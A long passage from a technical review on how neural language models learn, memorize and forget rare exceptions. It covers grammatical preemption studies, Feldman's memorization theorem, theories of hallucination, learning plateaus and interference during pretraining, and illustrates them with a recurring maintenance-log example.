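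Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Wang and colleagues looked only at the log loss on the unacceptable sentence, while Guo and colleagues subtracted the log loss on the acceptable one. Suppose the log loss is 30 bits on "She laughed me" and 20 bits on "She made me laugh". After more examples of the second form, the losses might fall to 29 and 17 bits. The gap has grown from 10 bits to 12, which looks like preemption, but the unacceptable sentence has become more likely. When Wang and colleagues measured this gap in their own models, three of the six verbs appeared to show preemption after all.

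The same problem affects the comparison of the two groups of verbs. Guo and colleagues selected the first group because one form accounted for at least 60% of each verb's relevant uses. A model that had learned only how often each verb takes each form would therefore give those conventional sentences a high probability and show a larger gap. The results are good evidence that models learn the usual form for each verb, but much weaker evidence that learning it suppresses the alternative.

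The gap is still the better measure for some purposes, such as predicting which of two sentences a model will choose. A model can avoid an error in practice because the correct form is much more likely. To find out whether training has taught the model that the other form is wrong, one has to measure that form's own probability. The studies also differ in things such as their verbs, their training text and whether the models were already trained, so the choice of measure may not fully explain why their results conflict.

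An experiment with an artificial language suggests how a model could learn that forms are related before it learns the restrictions on them. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained 100 tiny models on strings of words from four broad categories. These categories were divided into smaller classes, only some of which could go together. The models learned the broad categories first and the narrowest restrictions last. Partway through training, a model ranked some combinations it had never seen above others it had seen.

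This order fits how much each level helps predict the final restricted word. Knowing the word's broad category saves about 2.1 bits compared with guessing among all 170 words in the language, while each narrower level saves only 1 bit more. Rarity can't explain the order, because every training string obeyed all the restrictions.

### Familiar exceptions and new ones in large models

Most of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, so their exact counts and percentages don't apply to large ones. Larger models are better at the exceptions that appear in their training text. Guo and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which all had the same training data, and found that the correlation with human judgments rose smoothly from 0.52 at 160 million parameters to 0.78 at 12 billion.

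But a large model that knows the familiar exceptions may not extend them to new words of the same kind. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tested adjectives like "asleep" and "afraid", which sound wrong before a noun. People say "the sleeping cat" or "the cat that was asleep", but not "the asleep cat". In an earlier experiment by the linguists Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg, people also tended not to put invented adjectives of this type before a noun, although they had never heard them used.

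Bonial and colleagues had models choose between the two positions for real adjectives and for invented ones such as "asneld". The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people or models put adjectives like "asleep" before the noun than they put other adjectives there. A negative number means they followed the restriction.

| | Real adjectives | Invented adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| People | −58 | −26 |
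| GPT-5.4 | −72.5 | +10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −55 | −5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | −35 | +12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −67.5 | −7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −27.5 | −7.5 |

All five models followed the restriction for real words, and GPT-5.4 did so more strongly than people. For invented words, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed in the models. The comparison with people is approximate, because people produced their own sentences while the models chose between two, and a difference of 5 points is only two of the 40 test items. Still, no model came close to the human gap of 26 points for invented words.

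When Bonial and colleagues asked directly, the models sorted the invented adjectives into the right classes nearly 100% of the time. So they could recognise the exceptional words, but this didn't change their choices.

Restrictions that depend on meaning carried over to invented verbs somewhat better. English allows "sold her sister the document" but not "transported her sister the document". After reading four sentences that showed what an invented verb meant, GPT-5.4 chose the "sold her sister" pattern for 32.5% of invented verbs of giving and 20% of invented verbs of moving. The difference was 12.5 points, compared with 22.5 points for real verbs. GPT-4o-mini also kept most of its preference, but the other models kept little or none.

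Models may also do better with a new word if they have seen it in use. Bonial and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned a new verb from examples in one construction and then correctly predicted whether it could appear in another. The words that Bonial and colleagues invented never appeared in either of the competing constructions, so the models had to infer the restriction only from the class of word.

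If the same holds outside grammar, a large model could correctly predict what follows every dangerous error code in its training text and still treat a new code from the same series as harmless. It might do this even if it can identify the series when asked. Tests that use only codes from that text wouldn't reveal the problem.

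## When exceptions are stored one by one

A model that can't recognise a type of exception can still get individual cases right by memorising them. Image and text classifiers typically reproduce the labels of 95–100% of their training examples, including the wrong labels, even when they get only 50–80% of new examples right. Feldman argues that this much memorisation is necessary for the best possible accuracy when many kinds of case are rare, even though a memorised case may never come up again.

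### Why memorize something seen only once

Feldman models data as a mixture of many subpopulations whose frequencies the learner doesn't know. The learner may do badly on a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it. In a long-tailed sample of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of these make up roughly 1/n of the data and will probably come up again, while others are so rare that they almost certainly won't. A single example doesn't show which kind of subpopulation it came from, so the learner has to memorize examples from both kinds to do well on the first.

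One of Feldman's examples uses only two frequencies, and we can restate it with maintenance logs. Suppose each log names one machine. The right decision, repair or replace, depends only on which machine it is, and nothing about a new machine helps predict the decision. There are 500 common machines, which each appear in one log per 1,000, and 500,000 rare machines, which each appear in one log per million, so each group accounts for half of all logs. A learner trains on 1,000 logs.

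| Times a machine appears in training | Common machines | Rare machines |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 184 | 499,500 |
| Once | 184 | 500 |
| More than once | 132 | almost none |

If the learner memorizes every machine it has seen and guesses on the rest, it will be wrong on 34% of new logs. If it also guesses on the 684 machines that appeared once, it will be wrong on 43%. Nearly all the difference comes from the 184 of those machines that are common. Memorizing the other 500, which are rare, lowers the error by only 0.025 percentage points, so a learner that could identify the rare machines could safely ignore them. But the learner has seen each of the 684 machines only once, so it can't distinguish the rare ones from the common ones.

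### The theorem

Feldman proves that this cost is proportional to the number of examples a learner fails to fit, meaning that it gets them wrong even after training on them:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + Σ τ_ℓ × (number of points seen ℓ times that the learner gets wrong)

A point here is a single kind of case, such as one machine. The lowest achievable error is that of the best algorithm with the same data and the same prior knowledge, which may still be high. The weight τ_ℓ is the expected frequency of a point that appeared ℓ times in the sample. For points that appeared once,

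τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

where α is the frequency of a point drawn from the prior. The chance that a point appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so the ratio is the average frequency of the points that did. For the machines, it is 0.00027, or 0.27/n.

For a Zipf distribution with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally likely classes, a learner that guesses on those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimal 15%.

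The result depends on enough kinds having a frequency near 1/n. If ten machines, each in one log out of 20, replaced the 500 common ones, all ten would appear many times in training, so any machine seen only once would be a rare one. Memorizing it would have almost no benefit.

Feldman extends the argument to mislabelled examples. Fitting a label on a unique example is still the best choice if that label is more likely to be right than any other, though the learner loses less by not fitting it when another label is almost as likely. But if a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the learner can infer the right label from them and shouldn't memorize the wrong one.

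The theorem is about fitting examples, and a learner can fit many of them without memorization. To separate the two, Feldman uses the measure of memorization described earlier. Written out for a training algorithm A, a dataset S and an example i, it is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[right on i after training on S] − Pr[right on i after training on S without i]

If a label can't be predicted from the rest of the data, the learner can fit it only by memorizing it. The average memorization score over a training set is, in expectation, almost exactly the gap between training and test accuracy. A classifier that is right on 100% of its training examples and 75% of new ones therefore has an average memorization score of about 0.25.

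### Tests on images and text

Measuring memorization directly would mean removing each training example in turn and retraining many times. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used a method that needs less compute. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it.

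In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorized images were therefore only slightly more useful than average.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet. These pairs involved 2.9% of the test images, and most of those test images depended on a single training image. In CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, they found 1,015 pairs and retrained networks without the training images from those pairs.

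| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | All training images | Without the training images in the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 test images in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

Those 888 test images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The memorized images had helped the networks with a few similar images and had done almost nothing for the rest.

Some of these pairs are weak evidence for the theory. When a training image raised accuracy on its paired image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, an accident of how people assembled the collections. More than 80% of the pairs had smaller effects, and their images usually looked alike without coming from the same series.

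Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran similar tests on text. They trained DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, to judge film reviews, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and sort questions and answers by topic. They measured memorization without retraining, by estimating how the probability of an example's label would change if the example counted slightly less in training. On all three tasks, removing the most memorized training examples hurt accuracy more than removing random ones.

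The film reviews come closest to a rule with exceptions. Positive phrases usually indicate a positive review, but they make up 23% of the phrases in the average negative review. The share was 36% in the most memorized tenth of negative reviews and 15% in the least memorized tenth. One of the most memorized reviews calls a film "a monumental achievement in practically every facet of inept filmmaking". The words that contributed most to memorization tended to be words that usually appear with the opposite label. This suggests the model was storing cases where its usual rule fails. But Zheng and Jiang fine-tuned an existing model on at most 10,000 examples per task, so the result may not apply to pretraining.

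Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) survey this research in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* and object that it lumps valid but unusual examples together with errors. Methods that suppress the memorization of errors may then also discard unusual examples that a model needs. The learner in Feldman's model cannot tell such examples from errors, so the objection matters only if a learner has other information, as it often does. For example, anyone who reads English can see that the sarcastic review is negative and that its label is correct.

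### How far a stored example reaches

Real cases seldom repeat exactly, so a memorized example is useful only if the model gives the same answer to other members of its subpopulation. Feldman calls this coupling and measures it with a number λ between 0 and 1. The model's predictions for the stored example and for a random member of the same subpopulation differ by at most 1 − λ, and the extra error from not fitting the example is multiplied by λ. When λ is 1, a single stored example determines the model's prediction for its whole subpopulation, and when λ is 0, the theorem gives no reason to store the example.

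A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the answer of the most similar stored one. Coupling is strong in such a classifier if members of a subpopulation resemble one another more than they resemble anything else. Feldman also proves it for certain linear classifiers, and expects it in neural networks because they share some properties with both kinds of classifier.

Exceptions are hard to handle with this kind of similarity. A log with the dangerous error code may have the same pump, technician and readings as an ordinary log. If a nearest-neighbour learner had stored a million logs, 100 of them with the code, it could easily match a new log with the code to an ordinary one and predict "no fault". The stored exceptions would help only if the learner's measure of similarity gave the code far more weight than everything else, and a learner with such a measure would already have most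 of what it needs to detect the fault.

Memorization can help with new combinations when a model stores the parts of an example separately. Suppose a repair bill is the sum of the prices of the parts used, and the prices of common parts are known from many bills. If a bill for a £20 common part and a rare valve comes to £320, the valve must cost £300. We might learn from another bill that a rare sensor costs £500. A bill for the valve and the sensor together should then be £800, even if nobody has bought both at once.

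Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove for linear models that memorizing examples with rare features can help predict new combinations of those features. When feature frequencies fall off quickly enough, most examples contain at most one rare feature, so the model can estimate that feature's contribution from a single example. Any noise in that example becomes part of the estimate. If the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error on a new combination of t features that each appeared once is at most about σ²t.

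They also trained neural networks to add up three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest digit in training. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well on combinations with a 9 that it had never seen. A network that took all three images as a single input did much worse. In another test, they added characters from other alphabets that each appeared once in training. The first type of network could handle new examples containing two of these characters, but only if it had memorized the training data. A strong penalty on large weights prevented memorization and made the results much worse.

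In these experiments, the researchers designed the network to keep the parts separate. A language model that already represents error codes separately from the rest of a log might likewise learn what a code means from very few logs, and then apply that meaning to logs with new dates and pumps. But it would have to see each code at least once, because it would have no stored meaning for a new code, even one from the same dangerous series.

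### The cost of limiting memorization

Feldman's basic theorem puts no limit on the learner's memory. To study the effect of a limit, Feldman considers a learner whose memorization score can't exceed one half on any example. The table shows this effect in a problem with ten classes and Zipf frequencies.

| Kinds of case | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Added by the limit (percentage points) |
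|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 |

The limit does more than twice as much harm when there are fewer examples or more kinds of case. If the first two rows described two groups in one dataset, applying the same limit to both would hurt the smaller group more. Feldman cites experiments in which compressing a trained network hurt smaller groups more and increased errors most on atypical examples. Shrinking a model to save money may therefore increase its errors on exceptions while hardly changing its average accuracy.

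These results count errors by classifiers, but a language model that hasn't learned a fact can also output "I don't know." Two recent theories explain why it may give a confident wrong answer instead. One covers facts that were missing from the training data, and the other covers facts that were in the data but that the model had too little memory to store properly.

### Facts that never appeared in training

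Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. They assume that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one right answer drawn at random, and that the text sometimes responds "I don't know" instead. A hallucination is a plausible but false answer. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a base model, which has had only pretraining, is at least

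sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration.

Singletons, the cases that appear only once in a sample, matter even if the model gets them right, because their share of the sample is a good estimate of how likely the next case is to be entirely new. This result goes back to Alan Turing. In the machine example, 68% of the training logs involve a machine that appears only once, and 68% of future logs involve one that never appeared in training. The bound applies to any learning algorithm, even one with unlimited memory.

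Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure is the limit for very large datasets. For a perfectly calibrated model, their lower bound is about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million. They also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate at most about 13/√N above the share of facts that appear once, where N is the number of training examples, so with enough data the lower bound is nearly exact.

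A model that always responded "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all responses above a certain probability and how often those responses occur in the training text. If δ is not zero, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the log loss, so pretraining tends to shrink δ. Pretraining therefore tends to make a base model answer about as often as its training text does, whether or not it has learned the answer.

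Later training can change this, so Kalai and colleagues don't consider hallucination inevitable. They blame its persistence largely on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, including nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed. The version published in *Nature* is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

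Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a base model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They use Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory, in which a model produces statements without a prompt. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives some probability to statements that are not in its training data. They prove that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not, and that more training data alone can't prevent this. An uncalibrated model can avoid hallucination, but only by repeating statements from its training data.

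The proof assumes that true statements are a tiny share of all plausible ones, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for facts that follow a rule. For example, a model that has learned what an error code means can write a true sentence about a log it has never seen.

### Confident errors as a way to save memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a setting without the cause that Kalai and colleagues identified. In this "closed world", the training data include every fact, and any other statement counts as false. The model reads a plausible statement and gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the statement is a fact. The facts are random and make up a tiny share of all plausible statements, and the model's only constraint is memory.

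Guo and Li prove that the minimum memory per fact, in bits, is the KL divergence between the model's confidence scores on facts and its scores on false statements. Under log loss, there is exactly one best way to use a given amount of memory. Every fact gets the same high confidence, x. A share q of the false statements also gets exactly x, and all the others get 0. The memory needed is then

bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

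One can picture the model storing a short fingerprint of each fact and accepting any statement whose fingerprint matches a stored one. Some false statements match by accident, and each extra bit in the fingerprint halves the number that do. Programmers use a similar structure, called a Bloom filter, to check quickly whether an item belongs to a large set.

If facts and false statements have equal weight in the loss, the best confidence works out at x = 1/(1 + q), which gives these values:

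| Bits per fact | False statements accepted | Confidence in facts and accepted false statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With no memory, the model can only use the base rate as the probability that any statement is true. As memory grows, its errors become rarer but more confident. Even if the model accepted only 0.1% of false statements, a million plausible false statements for every fact would mean about 1,000 errors per fact. Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold that excluded these statements would also exclude all the facts.

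The model could save memory by forgetting some facts instead, but giving a fact a confidence of 0 makes the log loss infinite. It could also give all statements an intermediate confidence, but this would add a little loss on every one. Accepting a small share of the false statements results in a lower loss than either option.

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks scored some strings that weren't on the list as high as those that were. They used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. Guo and Li also fine-tuned an open model with 2 billion parameters on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers, and the excess was 14–22%. The theory predicts just two score values, but the scores spread out when facts had a low weight in the loss.

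These experiments used statements labelled true or false rather than next-token prediction on ordinary text. The theory also treats all facts as equally important to store. Gu and colleagues found that a model may store almost nothing about facts below a threshold frequency, so the theory applies best to facts above that threshold.

The two accounts of hallucination imply different remedies. If a fact never appeared in the training text, extra memory won't help, but a model that can distinguish the facts it has seen from those it hasn't can decline to answer. A model with too little memory can't reliably make that distinction, but more capacity would help, as would letting it look facts up. A real model probably has both problems, because its training text leaves out many facts and it stores others imperfectly.

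Both accounts are about facts without a pattern, but an exception with a recognisable cue has a pattern. If every log that contains the error code is unique, the singleton rate among those logs is 100%. A model with a working detector would still get 99% of the new ones right, because they all share the code. Memorizing the old logs one by one would not give a model this advantage.

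## Why base rates come first and rare lessons are overwritten

Gradient descent has to train the network to detect the error code from a hundred logs that contain it, scattered among a million. Nearly all the training before and between these logs pushes the network towards the ordinary answer. This delays when the network starts to learn the exception and can also erase what it learned from one of these logs before the next one arrives.

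### From single tokens to longer patterns

Early in training, a language model predicts each token about as often as it occurs in the text as a whole, whatever the context. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four small models of different designs, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. At about 200 points in training, they measured the KL divergence between each model's predictions and two simple baselines, the frequency of single tokens and the frequency of tokens given their immediate neighbours. All four models moved towards the single-token frequencies and then away from them. They came closest to the neighbour-based frequencies a little later, before moving on to more accurate predictions.

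Learning the base rate can make predictions of a rare word worse. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, which is too high for a word like "lollipop". As the model learned how rarely "lollipop" occurs, its log loss on the word rose above the starting level. The same would happen with the maintenance logs. A network that starts with equal chances of "fault" and "no fault" has a loss of 1 bit on a coded log, and that loss rises to about 6.6 bits once the network has learned the 1% base rate.

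Chang and Bergen also recorded when a model's score on each of 611 words was halfway from chance to its eventual best. Word frequency alone explained 91–94% of the variation in these times, but about 1% of the variation in the age at which children learn words.

Image classifiers go through similar stages. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained the same network on a set of small photographs and on three synthetic imitations of it. The crudest imitation preserved only the average image in each class and how pairs of pixels vary together. For about the first 50 training steps, a network trained on this imitation classified real photographs as well as one trained on the real set. With the two more realistic imitations, this held for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

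Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, proved that the frequencies of short token sequences are the equivalent of these statistics for text. They then generated random text that matched the Pythia models' training data in the frequency of single tokens or token pairs. The models' loss on this text was lowest after 64 to 256 training steps. It then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to predict structure that random text lacks. It later fell again, apparently because the models had learned to estimate a text's statistics from its earlier part.

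*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports the largest test so far, covering 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions matched single-word frequencies best at first, then word pairs, and so on up to sequences of five words. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones got worse. It worsened less in smaller models, which therefore stayed closer to the simplest statistics.

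Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency, sequence frequency and a word's similarity to its context together explain up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models give to words. That figure is an average over ordinary sentences, so it is weak evidence about how models handle exceptions. If an error code appears near the top of a log and the outcome at the bottom, no five-word sequence contains both, so a model that relied on such sequences would predict the base rate.

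It is still an open question why the order is so regular. Single-token frequencies are the simplest patterns in text, but they also affect every prediction. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that networks may really favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, which in most data are also simple. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott's models learned broad restrictions before equally common narrow ones.

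### How weak the signal from an exception is

For a rare exception, frequency alone is enough to cause a long delay. Suppose a model predicts "fault" from just two weights, one that applies to every log and one that applies only when the code is present. Under log loss, the average push on each weight is the average error in the predicted probability, counting only the logs to which the weight applies. If the model starts at 50%, the pushes are

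general weight: 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49 downwards

code weight: 0.0001 × (0.99 − 0.5) = 0.000049 upwards

The push on the general weight is 10,000 times stronger, so the model learns to predict the base rate while the code weight has hardly changed. Its predictions on coded logs are then further from the truth than before, but the push on the code weight only doubles, to about 0.0001. Some optimizers rescale these pushes, which can make the difference much smaller.

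This calculation also assumes that the network already has a feature that responds to the code. If it doesn't, the network has to build one from the same weak signal.

### The plateau before individual facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied what happens between learning the base rate and learning the individual cases. They trained a model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. The person's name and the type of attribute, such as birthplace, always came before the answer. Each attribute could be phrased in 25 ways, and the researchers held out five of these per person for testing, so a model couldn't do well by memorizing sentences.

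They compared the model's loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the loss of a model that has learned how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. There were 800 possible birthplaces, for example, so the baseline for a birthplace is log₂ 800, or about 9.6 bits.

Learning had three phases. The model quickly learned the overall distribution of answers, which brought its loss down to the baseline. The loss then plateaued for a long time before the model began to learn facts about individuals. The same pattern appeared with different learning rates and batch sizes, models of up to 400 million parameters, and a different kind of network.

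The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often, and a model must be trained on several biographies of the same person before it learns that the answers depend on who the person is.

However, the model was still changing during the plateau. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens. To recall a person's birthplace, the model has to attend to the person's name. Until it does, the error from a wrong birthplace mostly adjusts how the network processes irrelevant words. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues retrained the model using the attention patterns of a copy saved at a chosen point in an earlier run. When the copy came from after the plateau, the retrained model learned without one.

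The model learned more slowly with patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps than with patterns from an untrained network. At that stage, the copy was attending to the words that indicate the type of attribute, which were all it needed to predict the base rate. Learning the base rate had therefore temporarily made the individual facts harder to learn.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues made a person's frequency proportional to 1/rank^α, where α = 0 makes everyone equally common and α = 1 gives the Zipf distribution. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. A model can develop its recall mechanism on the common people and then use it for the rare ones, though it still learns the rare people's facts more slowly because they appear less often. Training on a small group first and then on everyone worked better than any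 fixed distribution.

By the same reasoning, a common error code could help a model learn rare ones, if the model can use the same mechanism to connect each code to its outcome. Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that ordinary text produces similar plateaus. A large model that has already learned to recall many kinds of fact may not go through a new plateau for each code.

### Which features a small network keeps

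A small network may never learn the individual lessons. Huang and colleagues explain this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* with a mixture of regression tasks, in which a network predicts several numbers from a list of inputs. Each task depends on its own set of features, and each feature has a strength that measures how much of the task it explains. All tasks share one layer of N units, so the network can represent at most N features across them. The network also receives a label for each task, so it doesn't have to infer the task from the inputs.

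The average loss is the total utility (task frequency times feature strength) of the features the network leaves out, so the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose there are three tasks, A, B and C, each with three features of strength 1, 1/4 and 1/9.

| Task | Share of examples | Utility of strongest feature | Utility of second feature | Utility of third feature |
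|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.700 | 0.175 | 0.078 |
| B | 25% | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| C | 5% | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

A network of width 5 learns all three features of A and the two strongest features of B. It learns nothing about C, although three units would be enough to represent the whole task. C's strongest feature has the sixth-highest utility, so a network needs a width of 6 to learn it. If C's share rose to 10% and A's fell to 65%, that feature would rank fourth, and a network of width 4 would learn it.

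This is the same kind of ranking as in the knapsack account, except that every feature takes up one unit of width. A task can be hard to learn because it is rare or because its signal is spread thinly over many features. In experiments where the rarer tasks were also more complex, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule by training networks of many widths on 32 tasks. The loss on each task closely followed the rule's prediction. In the simplest version, with one feature per task, a network of width N learned almost exactly the N most common tasks.

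### How common examples undo a rare lesson

The utility rule describes the best network of a given width, but gradient descent has to find that network from a few examples at a time. In the width-5 network, an example of task C pushes the units towards C's strongest feature, at the expense of B's second feature. B's second feature has the higher utility (0.063 against 0.050), so the average loss rises and later examples of B push the units back. Researchers call it interference when updates from common examples undo what a network learned from rare ones.

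Huang and colleagues give an example with a single unit and two tasks. If a rare example has turned the unit slightly towards the rare task, each common example then removes a fixed fraction of that shift. After G common examples, the share that remains is about

e^(−2ηG)

where η is the size of each update. With η = 0.01, 82% of the shift remains after 10 common examples, 14% after 100, and practically none after 1,000. In a simulation where 10% of the examples came from the rare task, a single unit ended up devoted to the common task. With two units, each specialised in one task.

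Larger networks suffer less interference because they have enough units to learn the common tasks more completely. A task changes the network only through the part that the network doesn't yet explain. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined push from the common tasks is at most

2√(λδ)

where δ is the unexplained part of those tasks and λ is their highest utility. Reducing δ to a hundredth therefore reduces this limit to a tenth.

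This result may not carry over fully to language. The regression tasks contain no randomness, so a network that has learned them stops making errors. But even a perfect language model is often wrong about the next token. The weight updates from those errors cancel out on average, but not within any one batch, so common text could disturb rare lessons even in a very large model.

### The same frequency with longer gaps

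If interference matters, a rare task should be harder to learn when its examples are far apart, even if their total number stays the same. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for a fixed number of steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch. The task always made up about 0.06% of the data, so with batches of 512 examples, they added about 20 rare examples every 64 steps or about 390 every 1,280 steps.

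Longer gaps between batches of the rare task reduced how much of it the network had learned by the end of training. The effect was much stronger in narrow networks, where the task's features appeared after each rare batch and then faded almost completely before the next. Wide networks kept part of what they learned from each batch and added to it. The gaps had little effect on common tasks.

The single-unit example explains the fading between rare batches but not why the gap between them matters. In that example, the long-run outcome depends on how many updates each task supplies and hardly at all on their order. The gap matters because of something that only the larger networks in the experiment have.

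### Rare tasks in language model pretraining

Huang and colleagues then tested the same ideas on OLMo, a language model whose code and training text are public. They trained versions with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with small amounts of an artificial task mixed in.

Each task used 100 random tokens, each secretly assigned a number from 0 to 99. An example consisted of two of these tokens followed by an answer. In the comparison task, the answer was one of two words, depending on whether the first number was smaller. In the addition task, the answer was the token for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the models saw only half of them in training, so a high score on the other half required learning the hidden order or the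 method of addition.

Task frequencies ranged from 0.0078 to 0.000000024. The lowest meant one example every ten batches, or about 5,000 in a full run. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller models and also did well on examples they hadn't seen. Models learned the comparison task earlier in training when it was more frequent. On the addition task, only the larger models went from memorizing examples to getting new ones right, and only at the higher frequencies.

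The small models failed at the comparison task when examples of it were rare, even though they were able to represent it. At frequencies between 0.0000024 and 0.000024, models of every size improved on the task, and any two with the same loss on ordinary text had about the same loss on the task. At a frequency of 0.00000024, or one example per batch, the smaller models' task loss levelled off, one model after another, while that of larger models kept falling. The evidence is weaker for the addition task, which small models may not have been able to learn at any of the tested frequencies.

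Longer gaps between examples also raised the models' loss on the comparison task. Huang and colleagues added 1 example to every batch, 10 to every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 to every hundredth, so the total was always the same. Short gaps made almost no difference.

To look for interference directly, they worked out which change to the weights would most reduce the loss on the comparison task. In the neurons most involved in the task, they compared this change with the one implied by each training batch, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the 1B model, the similarity was about 0.08 for batches that contained the task. The ordinary text in those batches had a similarity of almost exactly zero, so it had almost no effect on the task. In the 20M model, the similarity for ordinary text averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch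 to batch.

The positive similarity in the 20M result means that ordinary text was, on average, pushing the model in a direction that helps with the task. Huang and colleagues interpret the result as random collisions between ordinary text and the task. It does show that the two share weights in a small model, and the large variation suggests an unstable signal, but it doesn't show ordinary text erasing the task. The better evidence for erasure is that larger models kept more of the improvement from a batch with 100 task examples until the next such batch.

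### How long a lesson lasts

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed single facts through the pretraining of larger models in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about fictional people and places. In one version, each passage appeared ten times, once every 100 steps. The probability of the right answer jumped after each appearance and then declined until the next. The gains added up over many appearances because the model still had part of each gain when the next came.

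Forgetting in these models followed a power law, fast at first and then slower. This is much less severe than the exponential decay in the single-unit example, where a lesson soon vanishes. Models forgot a passage faster when it had been repeated exactly than when it had been paraphrased, and larger batches slowed forgetting.

A model may not remember something at the end of training even if it saw it many times early on. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts 256 times during one part of training, memorization peaked once the model had seen all the copies and then declined. Models that saw the texts early remembered them less well at the end of training than models that saw them late.

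Tests of finished models can miss this kind of forgetting. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tested whether an OLMo 2 model retained a detectable trace of documents it had seen once. Snapshots taken during the run showed that later training overwrote most of each document's trace. Yet at the end of training, documents from early in the run were as detectable as documents from late in the run, so the model seemed to have forgotten nothing over 45 billion tokens. This happened because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls during training. The late documents were more recent, but each had changed the model less, and the two effects cancelled out.

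But rarity doesn't always lead to failure. *LMEnt* tested a 1-billion-parameter model on real facts every 20,000 steps and counted how often each fact had appeared since the previous test. The model had newly learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times, and had forgotten roughly 5% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

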